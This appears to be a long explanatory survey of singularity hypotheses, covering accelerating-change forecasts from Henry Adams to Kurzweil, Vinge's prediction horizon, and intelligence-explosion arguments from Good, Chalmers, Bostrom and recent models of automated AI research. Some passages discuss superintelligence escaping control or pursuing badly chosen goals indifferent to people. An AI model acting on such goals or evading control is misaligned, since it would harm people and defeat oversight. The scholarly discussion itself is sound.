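# Singularity Hypotheses and Their Influence on AI Researchers and Public Expectations

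## What singularity hypotheses claim and how their influence can be studied

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that technological progress will reach a point after which human affairs change radically, quickly and perhaps unpredictably. In most versions the cause is a mind, usually a machine, that is more intelligent than any person. The phrase goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes this passage among the early statements of the idea. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the term.

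For a long time, the singularity was discussed mainly by futurists, philosophers and fiction writers, but companies that build AI now discuss it too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that over the course of a decade human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. If people who build, fund and regulate AI expect such an outcome, the expectation may affect what they do. Finding out whether it does is hard, partly because people use the key terms in different senses.

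### AGI, superintelligence and the word "singularity"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system would already be superhuman at many of them, since current models are strong in some areas and weak in others. Surveys of experts have often asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. A system might meet the cognitive definition years before it could do the work of a plumber or a nurse, so experts who agree about the technology can give very different dates if they use different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about timelines to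 such differences.

More evidence about what AI can do may not settle the matter. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, is wider because it includes any mind that thinks far better than people do in almost every field, however it is built. A program that beats everyone only at the board game Go does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues' definition is stricter than Bostrom's. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on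 a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The 2010 limit rules out the possibility that the experts build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

The mathematical meaning of "singularity" causes confusion. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, the curve can reach infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Genewein and colleagues point out that only this second pattern, hyperbolic growth, contains a real singularity, although people now use the word for any very rapid take-off of AI. Sandberg complains that some readers take the word literally and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, even though few if any of the writers in Sandberg's review think infinite progress is plausible.

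### Three hypotheses under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted the main versions of the singularity hypothesis into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

The school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technological progress speeds up further progress. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, which is too little if change is speeding up. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including human-level AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

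Vinge's version is the prediction horizon, or "event horizon". Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about the world after a superhuman mind appears, because knowing what such a mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as it is. In the same way, a person must play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

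The intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, is a feedback loop. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence also speeds up its own improvement. In the strong version, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average below one, the process dies out. If the average were one half, for example, all the improvements following an initial gain would add up to just one more gain of the same size (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …).

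One can consistently believe all three core claims, that change is accelerating, that smarter minds would make the world stranger, and that such minds would be good at designing their successors. The strong versions of these claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The forecast contradicts the prediction horizon, under which nobody can say anything about that period. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress leaves the old curve as soon as faster minds take over the research. The prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict too, because saying that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

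These differences matter for influence as well as logic. Someone who trusts the smooth curve has a date to plan around. Someone who accepts the horizon in its strong form has little reason to plan in detail for the period beyond it, and someone who believes in the explosion has strong reason to care who achieves it first. A researcher who asks people whether they "believe in the singularity" may therefore be combining groups whose beliefs would lead them to act quite differently.

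Dividing the hypotheses into three schools is also a simplification. Sandberg lists nine meanings from the literature. Besides the three above, they include technology that improves itself without any special role for intelligence, simply the emergence of superintelligence, and a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells first joined into bodies. In another, growing complexity makes society unstable until a crisis changes how it works. Another is the inflexion point, when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is nearly the reverse of what most people mean by a singularity. The ninth is literally infinite progress. Authors also differ on whether the change would begin in one small group or across the whole economy, and whether it would take hours or generations. Sandberg nonetheless finds that the nine meanings fall mainly into the same three groups, and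 credits Bostrom with noticing this in 1998.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concludes that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Some of Sandberg's meanings would not meet all three criteria, so this definition excludes some uses of the term. Eden divides the remaining accounts into two scenarios. In one, the superintelligence is artificial, and many authors fear it. In the other, people enhance their own minds until their descendants are superintelligent, and most authors who describe this scenario welcome it. Newspapers regularly confuse the two.

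Eden also separates the hypotheses from the popular image in the *Terminator* films, where a hostile machine intelligence sends robots to hunt people down. Eden reports that nearly all the scholarly accounts reject that story because it gives machines a human emotion, malice, for no stated reason. Scholars who fear superintelligence worry about indifference. A builder who destroys an anthill to make way for a motorway has nothing against ants, and a very capable system with a badly chosen goal might treat people the same way. Criticism of the film's plot therefore doesn't address the hypotheses. Eden co-edited a scholarly volume on singularity hypotheses and wants the debate taken seriously, so "nearly all" comes from an interested party. The distinction still holds, because a hypothesis has premises that somebody can test or dispute, while the film image has none. That image may well do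 more than any hypothesis to shape what the public expects.

### Truth, belief and influence

Discussions of the singularity often conflate three questions: whether a given hypothesis is true, how many people believe it and who they are, and whether believing it changes what they do. Answering either of the first two does not answer the third, because people can invest a great deal of money on the basis of a false belief or hold a true one without acting on it.

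Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe one way that belief in AGI might matter whether or not it is correct. A company that expects AGI to transform the world has a reason to reach it before its competitors. If several companies reason like this, they will race, even if AGI is out of reach. If it is within reach, their spending may bring it closer, which would make the belief a self-fulfilling expectation. This is an argument about incentives, and showing that companies do race for this reason would require separate evidence.

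An inevitability claim is a claim that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, which is stronger than a confident forecast. Someone can put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90 per cent and still think that a treaty would cut it to 20 per cent, which a person who thinks AGI is inevitable cannot consistently believe. Fisher and Severini make a similar distinction among people who expect AI to transform society. Vinge and Kurzweil treat the transformation as certain, while Bostrom treats it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. The condition about trends leaves room for human decisions, since governments and companies can interrupt a trend.

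In ordinary speech, claims about existing AI can be hard to distinguish from claims about future AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally, a senior vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia: "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Strictly speaking, the remark is about algorithms that anyone can already read, but a listener could easily take it to be about all future AI.

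Inevitability claims matter for influence because they bear on people's sense of agency, here meaning the belief that they or their group can change whether, when or how a technology arrives. Experimental psychologists generally use the phrase more narrowly. In the studies that *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* reviews, it means a momentary feeling of control over one's actions and their effects. The broader belief is closer to ideas from the psychologist Albert Bandura, which *We Need to Change* applies to social and ecological change. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action, outcome expectancy is the belief that the action will have a certain result, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can bring the result about.

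An engineer at an AI company may be quite sure that she could resign in protest, and equally sure that a colleague would take over her work the next morning. Her self-efficacy is high, but her outcome expectancy, the belief that resigning would change anything, is close to nil. An inevitability claim implies that she is right to expect so little, and that engineers acting together would achieve nothing either. Research on social movements suggests that this could matter. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* reports that people are more likely to join collective action the more effective they think they and their group are. Whether the same holds for staff in AI laboratories, who have salaries and careers to consider, is an open question.

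### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single method covers the whole path from an idea to an action. Researchers who study texts, for instance, read documents with a fixed set of questions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) includes a question about whether a text depicts AI development as inevitable or as something people can shape. Researchers can use the answers to describe the document, but not to tell whether it influenced its readers.

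| Kind of evidence | What it can establish about influence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether a belief would give its holder a reason to act in a certain way | Whether anyone holds the belief or acts on that reason |
| Text analysis | Which claims people make in public, how often, and in what words | Whether the authors mean them and whether readers accept them |
| Surveys | How common a belief is among those who answer, and which other opinions go with it | Which opinion came first, and what the people who did not answer think |
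| Interviews | Where people say they met an idea, and how they explain their choices | How common such cases are, and whether the explanations are accurate |
| Experiments | Whether a message changes answers, since chance decides who sees it | Whether the change lasts or affects conduct outside the study |
| Recorded conduct | What people and companies did, and when | Why they did it: profit, rivalry and belief can lead to the same act |

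Surveys need the most care because their results are the easiest to read as evidence of influence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers conducted in the summer of 2024. Among respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, a term the survey left undefined. Those who agreed were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

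Belief in inevitability may make researchers want to hurry, since caution looks pointless if the result is fixed. Or researchers who already want fast progress may find it comforting to think that nobody could have prevented it. Something else could also produce both opinions, such as an employer or a circle of friends where both are common. The format of the questions may contribute too, because both items asked for agreement with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement.

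The response rate was 7.6 per cent, so the results could reflect a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who takes part. If enthusiasts who think AGI inevitable and doubters who want to slow down were both more likely to reply than colleagues with mixed views, opinions on inevitability and on slowing down would be more closely linked in the sample than in the profession.

An association in the survey explains little by itself. For example, 5 per cent of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named privacy as their main worry about AI, compared with 2 per cent of those who did not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but no singularity hypothesis offers an obvious reason for it. O'Donovan and colleagues note that their test establishes a difference in proportions, not a cause. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over several years to learn which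 opinion comes first. To test whether the belief causes the worry, they would have to change the belief in a randomly chosen group and see whether the worry changes too.

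## Accelerating change and the limits of prediction, from Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The idea that progress is accelerating towards a break is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams put numbers on it in *A Law of Acceleration*, the chapter of his autobiography that covers 1904, using coal as his measure of progress. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. Part of the rise came from better engines, which by 1900 got three or four times as much power from each ton. Adams checked the doubling rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

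Adams then projected the rate forward and concluded that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power of 1900 about a thousandfold. World energy use rose only about tenfold over the twentieth century, and improvements in engines make up little of the difference.

Adams thought change accelerates because nature's forces pull on the human mind as the sun pulls on a comet, and each force that people master strengthens the pull. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which he dated 1 January 1909, he turned this idea into a formula. In his scheme, history passes through phases, as ice turns to water and then to steam, and each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years led to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase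 would last about 17½ years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

Adams noted that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the end would come in about 2025 instead. Moving one boundary therefore shifts the forecast by a hundred years. The forecast also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. Counted in months, thought would have reached its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams signed the essay. However, he offered his figures as a convenience and left the real mathematics to physicists. He also allowed that thought might level off into a long stationary period.

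### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that doubles every ten years, like Adams's coal power, grows exponentially. Its growth is proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx, and the solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. x is finite at every date, however large k is.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate, kx, rises as x rises. Rearranging gives dx/x² = k dt, and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). At t = 1/(kx₀), the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. With k = 0.02 a year and x₀ = 1, that happens after 50 years.

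With these values, both curves start out growing at 2 per cent a year. After ten years the exponential has reached 1.22 and the hyperbola 1.25, a difference that would be easy to miss in rough historical data. After 40 years they have reached 2.2 and 5, and after 49 years 2.7 and 50. Someone with only the early data can fit either curve, so whether their forecast contains a singularity depends on which equation they chose.

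### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a hyperbola of this kind in *Science*. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. People communicate and cooperate, the three argued, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural obstacles, and its growth rate rises with its size. They fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

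N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was only about 7 per cent. The formula becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday, though the fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. In *1960*, an essay on the episode, Scott Alexander calls the exact day mostly a joke.

Here are the formula's values for the start of several years, beside United Nations estimates of the real population.

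| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population exceeded the model's forecast. Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast for years, titled a 1987 note on it "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone judging the model by its record then would have trusted it more than in 1960. But its forecast for 2025 was nearly twelve times the actual population, and 13 November 2026 passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

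The fit broke partly because of biology. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5 per cent in 1960, 4 per cent in 2002 and 53 per cent in 2025. Four per cent is about the fastest that any country has grown through births alone. But the real growth rate peaked well below that, at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s. It is now below 1 per cent, because people in country after country chose to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and child survival improved. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, attributes the failure to the model's lack of a limit on resources, but this fits the history poorly, since birth rates fell while food per person was rising.

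Yakovenko re-examined the claim in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Early growth was close to exponential, and a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits only from about 1700. The pattern that the three authors traced over two millennia therefore lasted about three centuries. It ended when the behaviour behind it changed, and the earlier data contained no sign of that change.

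### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from a conversation that, like everything described above, did not involve machines that think. Ulam (1958) describes it in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, and gives no date or mechanism. He does not put the sentence in quotation marks, so the word may be his own rather than von Neumann's. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

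In the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, Vernor Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge saw this as a practical problem for writers like himself, remarking that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, he said that von Neumann's notion was not quite his. For Vinge, the fundamental cause is the use of technology to create something smarter than people.

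Ten years later, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mostly on its steady improvement. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more than generally assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

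Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. This makes his forecast easier to check than Adams's. He never presented the date as certain. In notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

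### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil based his argument on the smooth curve itself. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from a mistake he thinks nearly everyone makes, expecting the future to resemble the present. He developed the law in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and restated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Most of the work in an exponential process gets done in the last few doublings, and his favourite illustration is the Human Genome Project. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of a talk he gave that year, sceptics thought at year ten that the fifteen-year project was failing, but it finished on schedule.

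Kurzweil explains sustained exponential growth in technology as a series of S-curves. A new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. The simplest equation for this is the logistic, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is the ceiling. While x is far below L, growth is almost exactly exponential. Kurzweil claims that as one technology nears its ceiling, the pressure to find a successor grows and a new S-curve with a higher ceiling takes over. Growth across the whole series can then be exponential even though each technology levels off. Computing went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computation per dollar kept rising through every change.

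Kurzweil's statements differ on how fast overall progress accelerates. In the 2005 talk, he said that the rate of progress doubled about every ten years, so the next century would bring 20,000 years' worth of change at the current rate. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly that figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Letting the rate rise continuously gives about 14,800. Either way, the growth is exponential and has no singularity in the mathematical sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the term refers to a function shooting off to infinity, but then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend that proves the singularity inevitable, which an exponential trend cannot do.

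*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* takes up another of Kurzweil's claims, that one doubling would take fourteen years from 2000 and the next only seven. It extends the series to the fifteenth doubling, which would take about eight hours. The essay calls this absurd and attributes it to exponential growth, but exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Intervals that keep halving add up to a fixed total, here 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, so this version is hyperbolic in character and would reach infinity in 2028. Kurzweil clearly doesn't mean this literally. He expects AI to match people a year later, in 2029, and bases his dates on the cost of computing.

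### Objections to the law

One of Kurzweil's best-known charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. Some of this pattern would appear no matter what had happened. The gap between an event and the next one on the list cannot be longer than the time from that event to today, so recent events must have short gaps. People also remember the recent past in finer detail. For both reasons, a historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar line leading up to the telephone.

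Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists by different compilers show the same trend. That answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it does less to address the second problem, since all the compilers look back from the present. The futurist Alexander Chislenko made a related point in 1998, writing that people pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, and that those quantities are about to peak. Attention went first to population, then to energy use, spaceflight and computing. Vinge agreed, but answered that computing differs because it has a plausible connection with building a superhuman mind.

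Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, had assembled many of the milestone lists that Kurzweil used. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen of them and preferred the logistic, which implied that change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow from then on. Kurzweil answers such objections by arguing that individual technologies level off but new ones replace them, so overall progress continues. His evidence for computation per dollar is strong, covering more than a century and several changes of technology, but past replacements do not guarantee another. Modis's curve also implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, and lists of milestones are weak evidence for that. The AI progress of the 2020s is also hard to reconcile with a slowdown that should have begun decades ago.

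In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether economic statistics showed signs of a coming singularity. Computers can cause explosive growth only if the economy can easily substitute them for labour and other inputs. If it can, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Nordhaus found that most such tests failed. Some shares were moving in the right direction, but too slowly to reach the required levels for many decades, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

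Kurzweil has long argued that economic statistics miss much of the gain, because a phone that costs a few hundred dollars does what once required machines worth millions. This argument has some merit for productivity, but it does not affect the test of income shares, because dividing income between workers and owners does not require valuing the quality of a phone. Nordhaus's data predate the present generation of AI, but his tests remain usable, and an economic singularity should show up in them before it arrives.

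### The dated predictions in late 2026

*Halfway to the Singularity* separates Kurzweil's timetable into two steps: AI reaches human level by 2029, and people merge with it through brain-computer interfaces by 2045. He has kept to both dates. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he recalled that when he made the 2029 forecast in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference estimated on average that human-level AI was a hundred years away. He explained why he had done better by saying "I have a graph", meaning his chart of computation per dollar.

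As of December 2026, neither the 2029 date nor the end of Vinge's window has passed. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts' estimate of a hundred years now looks much less accurate than Kurzweil's estimate of thirty.

Kurzweil's criterion, however, is that AI can do anything a human can do, and it cannot yet. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, but only ones done on a computer. In figures Anthropic published in November 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals' work on 41 per cent of them. Thirteen months earlier the best agent had managed 2.5 per cent, so today's shortfall is weak evidence that his prediction for 2029 will fail.

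A forecast can be roughly right for reasons other than those its author gave. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest AI models grew four- or fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Computation per dollar took two years or more to double. Most of the growth therefore came from companies deciding to spend more money, which Kurzweil's graph does not show. If some of the people who made those decisions had read Kurzweil, his forecast may have helped produce the result it predicted, but the curve alone cannot show whether it did.

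Vinge's signs have held up quite well. Hardware progress did not stall in the early 2000s, although chip makers had to start running many processors in parallel. In 1998 he added a test about software. If engineers kept writing ever larger programs line by line, he expected the programs to become too complex to manage and no singularity to follow. If the most powerful systems instead came to rely on unpredictable, "biological" methods within ten or fifteen years, he would take that as a sign that the singularity was coming. Neural networks, which learn from data and whose workings their own makers only partly understand, became the dominant approach in AI from about 2012. Another of his signs, lasting technological unemployment, is not clearly visible. Studies published in 2026 disagree about whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

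The evidence for the 2045 date is much weaker. Kurzweil's prediction for that year has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then, while International Business Times reports a millionfold from his 2024 book. *Halfway to the Singularity* says the merger needs an interface with between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels. Neuralink's first implant in a patient, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. Reaching ten million by 2045 would take a doubling about every nineteen months. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. By Kurzweil's own method of extending a trend, the interface would be late. AI might speed up the engineering, but that argument doesn't rely on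 extending a smooth curve.

### What people can foresee beyond the horizon

In its strong form, Vinge's prediction horizon would make all forecasting pointless once a smarter-than-human mind exists, because that mind would be the main source of change and only an equally intelligent mind could predict what it would do.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A beginner playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but can be nearly certain who will win. Predicting a result requires less knowledge than predicting each step towards it. It still requires some idea of what the other player wants, and a machine's goals may be harder to know than a chess player's.

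In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian were among those who did not contribute, so the result is not a poll of expert opinion. Several contributors were science-fiction writers or enthusiasts for human enhancement, who might be expected to be sympathetic. Vinge noted with interest that their most common objection was to the prediction horizon. Other audiences had usually doubted that machines could match people at all.

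The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction usually means giving some outcomes better odds than others rather than being certain, and known limits already allow that. As far as anyone knows, no intelligence can send a signal faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. Vinge had played with the idea that any goal people could state and measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be.

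Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would shape the world according to its values, and that its builders could choose those values. Anyone who knew the values could then predict a good deal about the future. This assumes that builders can reliably give a machine the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If they cannot, the future becomes harder to predict, though for a different reason from the one Vinge gave.

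Hanson criticized the analogy that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they have no abstract thought, whereas people have language and general concepts and can grasp at least the outline of a more capable mind. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be harder to understand than past progress. He also said that nothing in his singularity becomes infinite.

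The milder claim is plausible, and it leaves room for planning. Bostrom observed that people who accepted the strong claim would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, since they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did. Hanson thought something like this was already happening. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many able people, and that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for analysing what might come after the singularity. This is one participant's impression of a small circle, so it cannot show how common the reaction was. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the change came slowly enough for people to steer it, speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

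## The intelligence explosion, from Good's argument to models of automated AI research

Vinge's horizon concerns what people can know once a smarter-than-human machine exists. The intelligence explosion concerns what such a machine can build. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and gave most of the paper to a theory of how the brain works. The argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences:

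1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also requires that each machine can improve on itself, that the improvements do not shrink to nothing, and that someone or something carries them out. Good did not argue for these conditions and wrote only that the fourth step would "unquestionably" follow.

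Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted on Bookmate, an e-book service). Many writers leave out this condition when they quote him. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before 2000, which was wrong. He also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

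### Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as three premises so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI will soon lead to AI+ (within decades), and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++ (also within decades). All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning wars, bans, lack of interest or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

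For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how the AI is built. If engineers copied a brain neuron by neuron, improving the method would make the copy more faithful but no more intelligent. In machine learning, by contrast, a better algorithm or a longer training run usually produces a better system. Chalmers wrote in 2010, before neural networks dominated the field, and their record since then has strengthened this premise.

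Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which rests on the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis and describes how it could fail. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could manage only a 5 per cent improvement in its successor, which managed 2.5 per cent, and so on, even an endless series of machines would end up only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer. Chalmers thinks larger gains are plausible. He points out that a small difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important, though one example from human history is weak evidence for a claim about machines.

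Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. For example, an explosion in programming ability might lead to an explosion in scientific ability but not in wisdom.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the question into one about speed:

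rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system itself supplies the effort, its optimization power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant. Growth can be hyperbolic if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and progress slows if recalcitrance rises quickly enough. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive once it began. Nobody had measured recalcitrance, however, so the formula helped frame the disagreement but could not settle it.

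### AI that does the work of AI researchers

The recent form of the argument requires only AI that can do the work of people who develop AI, much of which is programming, running experiments and interpreting the results, rather than a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, code, data and training methods for existing chips. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

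Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, each day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the result is off by up to a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

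If such a workforce doubles the efficiency of its own software, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder the next doubling is. Economists describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far).

Let A be software efficiency and F cumulative research effort. The definition of r gives

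A = aF^r

where a is a constant. To double A, F must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The extra effort needed for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) times the extra effort needed for the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort per month is proportional to A:

dF/dt = cA

where c is another constant. After each doubling, then, the workforce supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the growth in the work by the growth in the workforce shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

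2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. When r is 1.2, the factor is about 0.89, so if the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.3 months and the one after that 4.8. The infinite series of doublings would finish in 6 / (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months (4.6 years), unless some limit intervened. When r is 0.8, the factor is about 1.19, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

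| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

### Estimates of r

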